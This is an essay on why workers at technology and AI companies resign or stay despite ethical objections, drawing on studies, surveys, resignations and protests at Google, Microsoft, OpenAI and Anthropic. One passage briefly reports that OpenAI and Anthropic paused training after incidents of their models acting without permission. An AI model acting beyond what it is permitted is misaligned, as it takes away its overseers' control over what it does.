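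Researchers do not seem to have run these tests on technology workers, though the nearest experiments address parts of the question. Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, recruited people for short-term jobs in two online marketplaces and told some of them, at random, about the employer's social responsibility. In the first experiment, the information marginally reduced the pay they asked for. Friends would rarely hear about a job like that, so embarrassment or pride in front of others probably does not explain the result. Workers may have cared about the employer's conduct for its own sake, or they may have guessed that a responsible employer would treat them well.

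*Project Choice and Social Image Concerns*, a laboratory study by Cerrone, De Chiara and colleagues, found that wanting to look competent to an employer could lead people to choose unsuitable projects, though the effect appeared among men and only under some conditions. This suggests that an audience can change decisions about work, but the study tested an employer's influence on the choice between projects, not the influence of friends, family or colleagues on the decision to leave a job.

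### Worry about the next employer

Workers who have no ethical objection, and whose friends don't care, can still want to leave because the company's name could hurt their careers. The best-known evidence is *Does Financial Misconduct Affect the Future Compensation of Alumni Managers?* (Groysberg, Lin and Serafeim, 2017), which used a large executive search firm's records to compare the pay of 2,034 executives before and after they changed jobs. Some of them had once worked for a company that committed financial misconduct, but they had left before it happened and were not implicated in it.

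Those executives earned less in their new jobs than others with similar past pay, personal characteristics and positions. Money (2018) put the gap at about 4%, or at least $12,000, which implies salaries of around $300,000. Radical Compliance's *More Thoughts on the Misconduct Penalty* puts it at 4% to 10%. The association was stronger when the misconduct was more recent, and for finance executives who had held more senior posts at the company.

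Groysberg and colleagues also interviewed search consultants to find out how stigma could reach innocent people. A company considering a stigmatized candidate has to pay for background checks. If the checks clear the candidate, competitors don't know the result and would have to repeat the work, so the company can offer less and still expect the candidate to accept. Some employers don't check. George Serafeim told Money that firms sometimes refused to hire anyone from Lehman Brothers, the bank that collapsed in 2008.

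In laboratory experiments by Takuya Sawaoka and Benoît Monin, described in the Conference Board article, people also viewed a wrongdoer's colleagues with suspicion, even colleagues who had never worked directly with that person. The effect was stronger when the wrongdoer was a leader.

It's less clear that any of this gives people a reason to resign. The executives in the Harvard study had left early and still faced the penalty, because the company's name stayed on their CVs. Recent misconduct was associated with a larger penalty, so someone who resigns soon after a scandal may be looking for work when the penalty is larger. A worker who expects a scandal might still prefer to leave before taking a more senior post.

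It is also hard for a stigmatised worker to move to a more respectable employer. *Scandal, Associative Stigma, and Sorting in Labor Markets* combined employment records with experiments using fictional job candidates and employers. Workers whose managers had committed misconduct tended to end up at organisations that also had a history of managerial misconduct. The experiments suggested that fear of stigma played a part, and that these employers were more tolerant of stigmatised applicants. If so, some people who face strong disapproval of their jobs never get an offer like Dana's.

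These findings may not carry over to disputes about AI or military contracts. Almost every employer disapproves of false accounts, but employers disagree about whether building advanced AI is wrong. Several years at OpenAI might hurt someone's application to a campaign group but help them get a job at a competitor. When Money asked Serafeim whether the penalty could extend to roles outside finance, he wouldn't say.

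Career worries also produce much the same pattern as embarrassment in the tests above. They should be low while the company is unknown, rise after bad press and give workers a reason to prefer a better-regarded firm. A researcher could separate the two by studying workers close to retirement, who have little to fear from recruiters but still have friends and family.

### What technology workers describe

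Almost all first-hand evidence of social pressure in technology comes from a few people who chose to write or talk about their experience, usually after leaving. Their accounts rarely separate the effect of other people from other influences. Americans' unease about AI in 2026 may have led to more awkward conversations, but nobody has measured whether it did.

*Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026) is the most detailed account of these pressures at an AI company. Vendrov held a junior job at the company in 2022 and 2023. He wrote the account from memory, changed some personal details and warned that it favoured emotionally intense moments. In December 2022, a friend told him that he was obviously not happy at the company. He agreed, but he couldn't win the arguments with his colleagues and decided that he had to work harder and find better evidence. Because the friend commented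 on his mood rather than the company's reputation, a survey that asked only whether friends approved of his employer would have missed the conversation.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 looks more like a result of conviction than of social pressure. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners, and he gave up his equity to leave. That sacrifice suggests he felt strongly, although a person might also give up as much to escape the disapproval of people they love. His former colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

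People can also disapprove of a job without shunning the person who does it. The Effective Altruism Forum is a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good, some of whom work on safety at AI companies. A commenter on *Influence from within on AI doesn't work* cited a poll of the forum's users in which 60% wanted advanced AI never built, paused now or paused if a particular event or threshold occurred, and only 5% wanted to accelerate it. Yet in *Agrippa's Shortform*, an undated post, Agrippa asked why they kept meeting so many people who worked on making AI more capable when the community supposedly agreed that this was very harmful. Those people would presumably have stopped turning up if they had faced much hostility.

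Critics can also face pressure. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, a former effective altruism organiser writes that campaigning with PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of advanced AI, forced them to quit their job and eventually give up a community they loved. An AI company employee who shares those views and has friends in that community may have noticed these consequences.

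None of these people says they quit a technology company because a friend or relative asked them to. This may be because it seldom happens, or because a spouse's embarrassment sounds less impressive as a reason for quitting than a matter of principle.

### Colleagues as a reason to stay

Turnover researchers call people with many ties to their workplace and community "embedded", and use this to explain why they stay. The survey by Maertz and colleagues included a statement about losing valuable relationships with people at work by quitting. Respondents who were less attached to their coworkers in this way were more likely to intend to leave.

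Long hours probably strengthen these ties. TechSpot reported that some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic described weeks-long development pushes in which they worked more than 90 hours a week. Someone who works 90 hours and sleeps eight hours a night has 22 hours a week left for everything else, including any friends outside the company. If the worker also lives with colleagues, or has a partner at the company, resigning could change who they live with. It is unknown how many AI company employees live this way or how it affects their decisions.

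Colleagues can influence someone without threatening or even arguing with them. Vendrov recalls a lunch at which someone said they were all there because they worried about extinction. A teammate replied that some of them just thought the technology was cool. There was an awkward pause, and the subject changed. Vendrov had begun to doubt the company's strategy within weeks of joining, but he suppressed his doubts because his colleagues were brilliant, the leaders responded well to criticism, and he knew he tended to be too fond of his own theories.

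If several capable people who have studied a question disagree with you, it's sensible to take their view seriously. But they may all have joined the company because they already agreed with one another, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it seems. A newcomer can't easily tell whether this is the case.

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a study in which AI workers with safety concerns did not raise them in meetings because they feared damage to their reputations. Each person who stays silent makes their colleagues more likely to think that nobody else is worried.

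### Whether AI companies change their staff

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, has made the strongest version of the claim that employees adapt to their surroundings. In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Elmore (2025) told staff of frontier AI companies to quit. She argued that one person joining a company of 1,000 that has duties to investors and a race to win has no real chance of influencing it, and that "the influence goes entirely the other way". She called such people "frogboiled", after the story of a frog that fails to notice the water getting hotter.

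In 2016 Elmore favoured placing safety-minded people at OpenAI, because a small company's culture was still open to change. She thought that opportunity had gone by the time ChatGPT made the product valuable and the race obvious. She added that the damage spreads beyond the companies' own staff, because people who might speak out about AI risk hold back if they have signed non-disclosure agreements, hope to work for an AI company or don't want to fall out with friends who work at one.

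One reply called the advice overstated and probably harmful. Its writer said they had not seen people inevitably become corrupted, and asked what the corruption looked like in practice. This is a fair challenge, because Elmore's post gives no way to tell whether someone who joined with doubts and lost them after two years was corrupted or changed their mind for good reasons.

Another commenter listed reasons to work at an AI company despite the drawbacks, including well-resourced safety research, the ability to alert governments to problems and influence over other employees. Another objection was that insiders gain expertise and a platform, so outsiders listen when they do speak. Coxon's widely viewed resignation post supports that point, but he had to leave to write it. Hubinger's reply is a better counterexample because he criticised the company's preparations while still working there.

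A more sympathetic commenter suggested that almost everyone thinks they influence others more than others influence them. That can't be true of everyone, because the total influence people exert equals the total they receive. It may be true of a respected senior researcher who sways dozens of colleagues, but a new recruit at a company of 1,000 people will probably change more than the company does.

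Elmore's critics also asked whether a mass departure of safety-minded staff would leave the companies to people who cared less about safety. She replied that almost nothing would change at the companies, because they followed their own agenda whoever worked there, while the movement outside would become clearer about what it stood for. Even one important decision changed by a safety team would show that she had underestimated the influence of employees.

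Vendrov's account partly supports Elmore. He adopted his colleagues' view that he should keep an open mind, and he stayed when he sensed that the work was not what mattered. But he never lost his doubts, and he later published them. Researchers could use a difference-in-differences comparison to estimate how common gradual change is. They would survey people before they joined an AI company and again a few years later, and compare any changes with those in similar people who had turned down offers.

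The sympathetic commenter also suggested that people who take the job anyway live well below their salary, keep enough friends outside the company that they would still have a social life if they left, and plan how to check whether their views were drifting. They could also announce in advance the "red lines" that would make them leave. These steps are easier to arrange before starting than after several years of 90-hour weeks.

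A red line is, in Maertz and Campion's terms, a conditional plan to quit. Of the 159 people they surveyed, 52 had left on such a plan. For 45 of them the plan involved getting another job offer, and only seven had been waiting for something else to happen. Because the survey covered only people who had quit, it can't show how many others set a condition, saw it met and stayed.

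## Why many who object stay

Leaving costs money and effort, so a worker can sincerely object to what an employer does and still decide to stay. A simple rule describes the trade-off. A worker leaves when

moral cost + social cost > pay given up + cost of moving.

The left side includes only the costs that moving would remove. As with Dana, the engineer who wrote face-matching software, we can measure them by how much pay the worker would give up to be rid of them. The cost of moving includes the job search, any weeks without a salary, the loss of close colleagues and any forfeited shares.

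### A nonprofit or a rival

Elena, a hypothetical researcher at a frontier AI company, earns $550,000 a year. That is about what Anthropic was offering mid-level engineers and researchers in late 2025, according to a commenter on *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). She would give up $150,000 a year to stop doing work she thinks is dangerous, and another $30,000 to avoid her friends' disapproval.

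A safety nonprofit offers her $200,000 for a job that would remove both costs. A rival AI company, which she thinks is somewhat more careful, offers to match her current pay. Moving there would reduce her moral cost by $40,000 a year but her social cost by only $10,000, because her friends dislike all AI companies. She plans two years ahead.

| Over two years | Nonprofit | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Moral cost removed | $300,000 | $80,000 |
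| Social cost removed | $60,000 | $20,000 |
| Pay given up | $700,000 | $0 |
| Cost of moving | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Gain or loss from moving | −$380,000 | +$60,000 |

Elena moves to the rival, even though this removes only slightly more than a quarter of what bothers her. She would prefer the nonprofit to staying in her current job only if her moral and social costs totaled more than $370,000 a year, about two-thirds of her pay.

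If pay is equal, a small difference in how two companies behave can be enough to make someone move between them, but leaving the industry takes a very strong objection, so we should expect more moves than exits. Moves are also easy to arrange. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* describes the leading AI companies as a tightly connected group that hires from the same small pool of researchers. Besides money, those researchers care about ideology, computing power and influence over what gets built, so an outsider would struggle to tell which of them moved over ethics.

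Jacob Coxon left OpenAI for Anthropic in search of a more cautious approach, then quit the industry, according to The Brussels Times' *They're 'playing with our lives'* (2026). Anthropic had a reputation as the most cautious of the large AI companies. Someone who objects even there has no obviously better rival to join, so the remaining choices are to stay or to leave the industry.

The rule has limits. Some people won't do certain work for any amount of money, and few workers could say in dollars how much their objection matters to them. A researcher who already has several million dollars may hardly notice a pay cut that would force a colleague to sell a house. But the rule helps explain why two people with the same objection can make different decisions.

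### Why disliked work can pay more

If enough qualified people dislike a job, the employer has to raise the pay to fill it. Economists call extra pay for an unattractive feature of a job a compensating wage differential. Night shifts are a familiar example. Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, apply the idea to work that people consider immoral. In their model, a worker accepts a job if

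w − c − θm ≥ u,

where w is the wage, c is the effort the job takes, m is how immoral people think the work is, θ is how much this worker minds doing immoral work, and u is the value of the worker's best alternative. A worker with a high θ needs a higher wage to accept the same job.

The size of the premium depends on how many people the company needs. Suppose 100 engineers are qualified for a job. Of these, 60 do not mind the work and 40 would want an extra $50,000 to do it. A company that needs 50 engineers can hire them all without paying extra. A company that needs 80 has to pay the $50,000 to attract the last 20, and if it pays everyone equally, the 60 who do not mind receive it too. The model therefore predicts that disliked work pays more and attracts people who mind it less.

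Schneider and colleagues tested the first prediction on Swiss wages from 2010 to 2016. They asked students, and then a broadly representative sample of 303 people, to rate the morality of various industries. They expected weapons, tobacco and lending to be among those rated badly. An industry one standard deviation worse in these ratings, roughly the typical distance from the average, paid 7.4% to 14.8% more, depending on which industries they included and who rated them. They controlled for workers' age, experience and managerial duties, among other things, but lending may still pay well for reasons unrelated to disapproval.

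A laboratory experiment with 240 participants gives better evidence of cause and effect. Participants first played a dice game in which they could earn more by lying about a roll, but the lie could cost another person money and reduce a donation for malaria treatment. The researchers classed 66 of them as less concerned about morality because they lied for gain.

Participants then competed in groups of six, over 15 rounds, for work as advisers. In some groups, the job was to give honest and largely inconsequential advice. In others, advisers had to recommend the one option out of ten that cost the client money and reduced the malaria donation, while telling the client it would save the most children.

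- Nearly everyone applied for the honest job. For the dishonest one, the participants who had lied in the dice game applied 90.6% of the time and the others 61.6%.
- Of the others, 21.5% never applied for the dishonest job, though they could ask for up to 50 francs a round.
- The dishonest job paid 2.58 francs a round more on average. The wage for the honest job settled towards 2.90 francs, so this was a large premium, and it grew over the rounds.

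Participants could see one another's photographs and who had taken the work, so the premium may reflect worry about being judged as well as moral objections. That worry probably had little effect, since most of them were strangers.

In a second experiment, computer-controlled workers filled any job that people turned down, so refusing the work could not prevent any harm. The job involved choosing a false statement about gun violence for Americans to read and moving donations from a gun-safety group to the National Rifle Association, but workers could pay a small sum to move less money. Someone who cared only about the outcome should have taken the job and limited the damage. Yet participants with stronger moral concerns tended to avoid it. This suggests that knowing someone else would do the work anyway does not remove people's moral reluctance to take part.

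The researchers also surveyed people about real employers. Those who had behaved less morally in the dice game were more willing to work for companies and industries that others considered immoral.

These results don't show how much of an AI researcher's pay compensates for moral objections to the work. Pay would be high even if everyone approved of the work, because few people have the skills, and some researchers think the work is so important that they would accept less. But if the same sorting happens at AI companies, people who object strongly will tend to turn down offers or leave, and those who remain will on average mind the work less. A company can also respond to a scandal by raising pay, which would persuade some objectors to stay.

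### Shares and stock listings

AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, which usually vest (become the employee's own) in instalments over several years. An employee who resigns forfeits unvested shares but normally keeps the rest, although for a time OpenAI's exit agreements put even vested shares at risk.

Suppose Elena has decided to leave the industry, but $300,000 of her shares will vest in three months. Her moral and social costs over those months come to $45,000, so the rule implies she should wait. Vesting may therefore delay more resignations than it prevents. But if the company regularly grants new shares, she will always have another vesting date to wait for.

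Coxon told Mills that Anthropic staff must work there for six months before any shares vest. He left after four, though he still held shares in OpenAI from his previous job. Mills noted that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had worked at their companies for years and had presumably received their shares already. They gave up less by leaving, but their objections may have been just as strong.

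An expected stock market listing makes waiting more attractive, because staff may expect their shares to rise in value and become easier to sell. Anthropic filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, and by September observers thought its valuation could approach $2 trillion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). OpenAI was reportedly aiming for more than $1 trillion, on a timetable that had slipped towards 2027. Anthropic filed its prospectus in late October (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #192*), and on 19 November Mowshowitz wrote that he had heard the listing was due that day (2026, *AI #195*).

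Listings could eventually have the opposite effect. Once employees can sell their shares, some will have enough money to take a large pay cut or stop working. A rise in resignations in the months after a listing would be hard to interpret because it would include both people who had objected for years and people who simply wanted to retire.

Employees may also stay for shares they plan to give away. In a comment on Carlsmith's post, an Anthropic employee wrote that the company matched relatively early employees' donations of shares three to one, on up to half their holding. Later employees got a one-to-one match on up to a quarter. An early employee with $4 million in shares who donated half would send $8 million to charity, $6 million of it from the company. Someone who hopes to fund AI safety work could give up far more than a salary by resigning before the shares vest.

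Commenters also disagreed about whether shares affect employees' judgement. One asked Carlsmith why he was comfortable taking them, since he might one day have to say that releasing a model was unsafe. An Anthropic employee replied that he never noticed his shares influencing him when he argued for something commercially costly, and that his social environment and high-status job were much stronger sources of bias. Another commenter said that people are not aware of everything that influences them. Shares make leaving more expensive, and if that commenter is right, they may also ease employees' moral discomfort by making the company's conduct easier to excuse.

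### Visas and a weaker job market

Foreign workers often depend on an employer for the right to stay in the country. In the United States, someone on an H-1B visa, the main visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after resigning to find a new sponsor, change immigration status or leave the country. Someone partway through an application for permanent residence may have to repeat some steps with a new employer.

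These rules make a move to a large rival easier than most other ways of leaving. The rival probably has immigration lawyers and can file the paperwork before the worker resigns. A small nonprofit may never have sponsored anyone, and a worker may have no legal way to take six months off to think or to campaign against their old employer. A citizen and a visa holder with the same objections and salary could therefore make different decisions. Nobody seems to have measured how many objectors stay because of a visa.

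Layoffs between 2023 and 2026 also raised the cost of changing jobs for many technology workers. The falling quit rate suggests that by 2026 engineers could no longer count on finding another job as easily as Widder had told them they could in 2022. An engineer who earns $240,000 a year and resigns without an offer loses $20,000 in pay if the search takes one month and $120,000 if it takes six. Finding the next job first avoids this loss, but may mean staying much longer at the old one.

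Leading AI researchers have been less exposed to this, since companies still compete to hire them. But Axios reported that some worry their bargaining power will shrink as AI systems do more of the work of improving AI. A researcher who expects only a few more years of high pay might reasonably fear never getting another chance to earn the income they give up now, which could keep them at a frontier AI company despite their objections.

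### When companies paid dissenters to leave

Coinbase and Basecamp each offered months of pay to employees who disagreed with new limits on political discussion at work and chose to leave. The number who accepted gives some idea of how many had been staying only because they could not afford to go.

In September 2020, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase offered employees four to six months' severance pay to leave if they disagreed with chief executive Brian Armstrong's request to keep politics out of work. Armstrong had apparently made the request after a walkout over the company's stance on Black Lives Matter (Roberts, 2020, *Coinbase sees 5% of employees depart in wake of politics controversy*). About 60 people, or 5% of the staff, accepted the offer (Shen, 2020, *Coinbase says 60 employees are leaving over its apolitical stance*).

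The final total was probably slightly higher. Armstrong said a few conversations were still going on, and around 8% of staff had expressed interest, according to Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase to Lose Dozens of Staffers Over Ban on Politicking* (2020).

Basecamp, a small software company, announced similar limits in April 2021. It offered departing employees six months' salary if they had worked there for more than three years and three months' salary otherwise. The Verge reported that roughly a third of Basecamp's 57 employees accepted, or about 19 people. That figure came from a journalist's sources, but it fits the number of employees who announced on Twitter that they were leaving.

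Basecamp's offer was no more generous than Coinbase's, yet about six times the share of staff took it. Basecamp's staff may have objected more strongly. The company was also small enough for everyone to know who was leaving, and many accepted shortly after an angry all-staff meeting. Coinbase's staff had a financial reason to stay, because the company listed its shares about six months after making its offer.

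The Coinbase and Basecamp cases don't clearly show how many people would leave over ethics if they could afford it. HR Dive reported that the dispute at Coinbase was about whether employees should discuss causes unrelated to the company's mission, including public policy outside cryptocurrency. Someone could think cryptocurrency was good for the world and still leave because they wanted to talk about racism at work. At Basecamp, many employees were also angry about how the founders had handled an internal dispute.

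The offers also attracted people who were going to leave anyway. If Coinbase's normal voluntary turnover was near the 13% a year that Mercer found across US organisations, about 78 people would have left within six months even without an offer. All 60 who accepted could, in principle, have been among them. At the same rate, Basecamp would have lost only about four people in six months, so its 19 departures are much harder to explain as ordinary turnover.

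We also don't know how many employees objected. If 10% of Coinbase's staff strongly opposed the policy, up to half of them may have left, but if 50% opposed it, at least 90% of them stayed. A better test would be to offer the same payment to staff at two similar companies, only one of which has a disputed product, and to ask both groups beforehand what they think of their employer.

### Staying to influence the company

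Some objectors would stay even if they could leave without losing anything, because they think they can do more good inside. They weigh that good against their moral objections to the work. This argument is especially common among people who work on safety at AI companies.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, left the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy in late 2025 to help Anthropic decide how its AI model Claude should behave. He explained at length why he took the job even though he thought that AI had at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, that no company had an adequate plan, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk.

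His main argument was that frontier AI companies can do some useful things better than outsiders can, such as sharing credible evidence of danger or setting an example in how to test for it. He thought Anthropic was unusually likely to do these things, and that this probably outweighed its part in speeding up the AI race. He was unsure about that, but he did not think the decision depended on it, because one person's work can do good even at a company that does harm overall. He also argued that a pause in AI development would mainly buy time, and that someone would have to use that time to learn how to make AI safe.

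Carlsmith accepted several of the objections in part. He agreed that Anthropic was already absorbing much of the available safety talent and that joining would add to the problem. To protect his independence, he arranged to write about AI in a personal capacity, with company approval needed only for writing about his work there. He said that if this arrangement stopped working, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave.

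Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, made the opposite case in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026). He conceded that employees have access to far more information and resources than the public, but argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with the goal of releasing the next model. He also rejected the claim that each company must win because its competitors, or China, would be worse.

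Bengio also drew on his own experience. For years he had played down colleagues' warnings because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm, and he called this motivated reasoning. He quoted Coxon's description of colleagues who had accepted that the race was happening and tried to make their own work as safe as possible. Bengio was also recruiting for LawZero, a nonprofit he had founded to build safer AI, and wrote that it lacked time and people. He therefore had an interest in the outcome, but he could also offer some of those who left another way to work on the problem.

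People who stayed at Anthropic had already answered much of this. Samuel Marks, who leads one of its research teams, spoke out without resigning, as Hubinger did. When Coxon resigned in September, Marks publicly agreed that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. Nolan reported that Marks said companies keep building it because of commercial pressure and the fear of "less responsible" competitors. If the second reason is sound, a cautious company that lost its safety staff, or stopped altogether, would leave the field to others.

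Joe Benton found the same argument less persuasive after working on Anthropic's safety team. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he wrote that many safety researchers feel trapped, because less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, and they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. He decided to join METR, which independently assesses risks from AI systems. He argued that the public could not control a danger it could not see, and that outside checks would change the companies' incentives.

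The disagreement is partly about who would replace the person leaving. If a company replaced a safety researcher with someone just as careful, the researcher would lose little influence by going and could do useful work elsewhere. If the replacement cared less, or the company did not fill the post, they would lose more. It also matters whether leaving would put useful pressure on the company or governments. *Safety conscious researchers should leave Anthropic*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that may be partly ironic, predicts that governments would take decisive action if researchers publicly quit and warned of a risk above 10%. Several researchers have quit with similar warnings, and the companies are still building more powerful models.

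Evidence on whether insiders can change what a company does is mixed. More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Nolan reported that OpenAI and Anthropic, partly in response, took steps to pause training while they investigated incidents of their models acting without permission. However, OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

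Former staff tend to be more pessimistic than current staff about their influence over an employer. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese commentary, describes New York Magazine's interviews with eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. One complaint was that leaders listened carefully and promised to change but did not act. People who found that they had no influence are more likely to leave, so both former and current staff may generalise too much from their own experience.

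The second experiment by Schneider and colleagues offers some unexpected support for staying. People hired for the harmful job paid to reduce the harm more often than people hired for a beneficial job paid to increase the benefit, even though the harmful job attracted workers with weaker moral concerns. The researchers were not sure why, but suggested that the higher wage may have made workers more willing to pay, or that some wanted to make up for having taken the job. Those workers could reduce the harm for only 0.20 francs and without permission, whereas a safety researcher who wants to delay a model usually has to persuade people who would lose money by agreeing.

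## Petitions and walkouts, and who leaves after them

Employees who can't change a company's decision alone can join colleagues in signing a petition, walking out for a day or refusing to do certain work. Many who take part want to stay and want their company to behave better, but some leave afterwards, and companies dismiss others.

### How a protest leads to departures

Before a protest, workers who object may stay because they think executives don't know how many employees agree with them. If hundreds sign a letter and the executives go ahead anyway, those workers lose that reason to stay. Some leave quickly, as Liz O'Sullivan did the day after Clarifai's chief executive answered her group's concerns. Others wait for months in case another letter works better.

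Organisers may also leave because a manager dismisses them, or takes away the work they care about until they resign. Colleagues may then leave because of how the company treated the organisers.

Something similar can happen after a dispute over research. In late 2020, a Google manager demanded that Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, retract a paper criticising a technology behind some of the company's search results. Gebru left in December, and Google fired her co-author Margaret Mitchell in February 2021. Samy Bengio, a research manager, resigned that April. Fortune (2021) reported that a reorganisation had cut his responsibilities and that his farewell email did not mention either woman. He may have left because of their treatment, his reduced role or something unrelated. Gebru's departure is also hard to classify, because she called it a firing and Google said it had accepted her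 resignation.

Protest can also persuade people to stay. A campaign gives objectors allies and a reason to wait, and if it succeeds, they may no longer want to leave. Protest could therefore either raise or lower attrition overall.

If a company fires 20 people for a sit-in, the dismissals add to its attrition but don't count as ethical departures. Some of those people might have resigned over the same issue a few months later, so firing protesters can increase attrition while reducing the number of ethical departures.

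### What researchers have found about protesters

For *The Future of Tech Labor* (2025), Sum, Konvicka and colleagues interviewed 44 people who had organised technology workers at 28 American workplaces. They found participants through social media, a labour group's Slack channel and flyers at an organising conference, so the sample consists of unusually committed people. Three of the four researchers had been heavily involved in union campaigns. The interviews are useful for understanding what happens to organisers, but can't show how often it happens.

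Most of the campaigns put pay and job security first, though many organisers saw ethical responsibility as part of the same struggle. One data worker came to believe that the data they labelled had helped train weapons, and was angry that nobody had asked for their consent. The researchers also cite work by Tan and colleagues, in which taking part in social and ethical activism strongly predicted labour organising. Someone who first protests about a contract may therefore stay to build a union.

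Retaliation sometimes produced more protest. Two interviewees said their union campaigns began after the company fired people who had spoken out. Layoffs were more effective at stopping a campaign, because people worried they would be laid off next. One company shut down its internal Slack for several weeks after learning of union activity, so organisers could not see who still worked there.

At another company, management followed a round of layoffs by offering every employee a payment to leave. The remaining organisers and most of their colleagues accepted, and the union dissolved. The offer resembled those at Coinbase and Basecamp, but it removed the people who were trying to change the company from within. Many of those who accepted came to question their decision because they were still unemployed or could not find a job that paid as well.

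A customer support worker from that company also described colleagues who refused to join the union because they were already looking for another job. This is the problem Hirschman identified, that people push less for change when they can easily leave. The worker argued that conditions were no better elsewhere, so people should improve the workplace they had.

In *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide*, Abdalla (2025) tried to count protests by searching American newspapers up to March 2025 for reports about workers at Google and Microsoft. He narrowed 11,859 articles to 154 relevant ones and found 153 separate actions, ranging from lawsuits to resignations.

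- Anonymous leaks to the press made up 22% of the actions. Petitions and other quiet internal protests made up another 22%, and lawsuits 16%.
- The most common cause was pay, benefits or employment status, at 28%. Opposition to war or support for Palestinians accounted for 14%.
- The number of reported actions peaked in the late 2010s and then fell.

The fall could mean that workers protested less or that newspapers lost interest, and Abdalla's data can't separate the two.

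Abdalla also asked current and recent employees who had taken part in protests to compare 37 kinds of action by risk and by impact. They tended to rate the riskier actions as more effective (correlation 0.58). Only five people completed the whole exercise, all of them activists, and Abdalla favours more confrontational protest. Still, the result suggests that experienced protesters do not expect to achieve much without putting their jobs at risk.

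### Maven, Dragonfly and the Google walkout

The Maven protest is the best-known success. Google's role in the project became public in March 2018, and by April 3,000 employees had signed a letter against it, according to *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020), a review of protests by AI researchers and technology workers. Nearly 4,000 eventually signed. In June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published AI principles that included a promise not to develop AI for weapons.

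About a dozen people reportedly resigned over Maven, or 0.3% of the signers. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had about 85,000 employees at the time, so the resignations came to 0.014% of its staff. At the 9.9% voluntary turnover that PwC found in US technology in 2025, a company of that size would lose about 23 people a day, roughly twice the reported number of Maven resignations. Even if the true number was ten times as high, it would be only 0.14% of staff.

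These numbers don't measure how much the resignations influenced Google. Executives faced a petition, resignations and bad press at the same time, and may have expected many more people to leave if the contract continued. Ending the contract may also have kept some employees who would have left next.

In August 2018, journalists revealed Project Dragonfly, Google's secret plan for a censored search engine in China. About 1,400 employees signed a letter of protest. Jack Poulson, a senior scientist, resigned over what he called a "forfeiture of our values". He believed he was one of about five people who left over the project. Five departures would be about 0.4% of the number of signers, close to the proportion for Maven, but the count is only Poulson's estimate. Google later dropped the project.

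Workers who have helped to stop one project may still leave if they expect to have to do it again every few months. Dragonfly came to light only two months after Google had given way on Maven. Belfield quotes an email in which two anonymous employees described organising against each new project as "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

The largest protest took place in November 2018, when 20,000 Google employees and contractors walked out for a day over the company's handling of sexual harassment and misconduct. Belfield credits the walkout with helping to end forced arbitration for full-time staff, a rule that had kept them from taking such complaints to court.

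By July 2019, four of the seven main organisers had left Google. Two of them, Claire Stapleton and Meredith Whittaker, had said in April that managers were retaliating against them. Stapleton said her manager had told her she would be demoted, and Whittaker said she had to abandon her outside work on AI ethics to stay at the company. Google denied retaliating.

At a normal turnover rate of 9.9% a year, the chance of four or more of the seven organisers leaving within eight months would have been about one in 2,000. Ordinary turnover is therefore an unlikely explanation, but people who lead walkouts may be more willing than most to change jobs. The calculation doesn't test whether retaliation, disillusionment or something else made them leave.

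### When the company fires protesters

Protesters who left Google over Maven mostly resigned, but in several later disputes the company dismissed them. In 2019, it fired three employees who had campaigned against its work for US Customs and Border Protection. According to the labour law blog OnLabor, the acting head of the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces American labour law, later said that Google had "arguably violated" the law by firing them.

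The biggest round of dismissals followed protests over Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal that Google and Amazon signed in 2021 to provide cloud services to Israel. In 2024, employees held sit-ins at Google offices, and the company fired over two dozen people, according to Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*. TIME reported that nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter the same year asking Google to drop its contracts with military organisations. Nobody has published a count of the people who resigned over Nimbus.

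The contract was also much harder to abandon than Maven. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that its terms barred either company from shutting down its services in Israel or denying them to particular government bodies. Abdalla argues that companies now use such clauses to protect contracts from worker pressure. Staff can still damage a company's reputation, but executives can reply that they cannot legally grant the demand. Google has said that its work with Israel is not directed at highly sensitive or classified military uses.

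Microsoft also fired protesters. It dismissed Joe Lopez, an engineer, after he interrupted its chief executive's keynote in May 2025 to protest the company's work for the Israeli military. In August, it fired four more people after protests that included a sit-in at its president's office. A month later, it cut off some services to an Israeli military unit after The Guardian reported that the unit had used them to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. A company can therefore punish protesters and still grant part of what they want, although the newspaper's report may have influenced Microsoft more than the protests did.

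Dismissals can frighten people who did not take part. *Weaving Privacy and Power* (2022), based on interviews with 29 technology workers who had organised colleagues, lists retaliation among the most common risks. Some frightened employees will keep quiet and stay, and others will leave without giving a reason.

### Google's Pentagon deal in 2026

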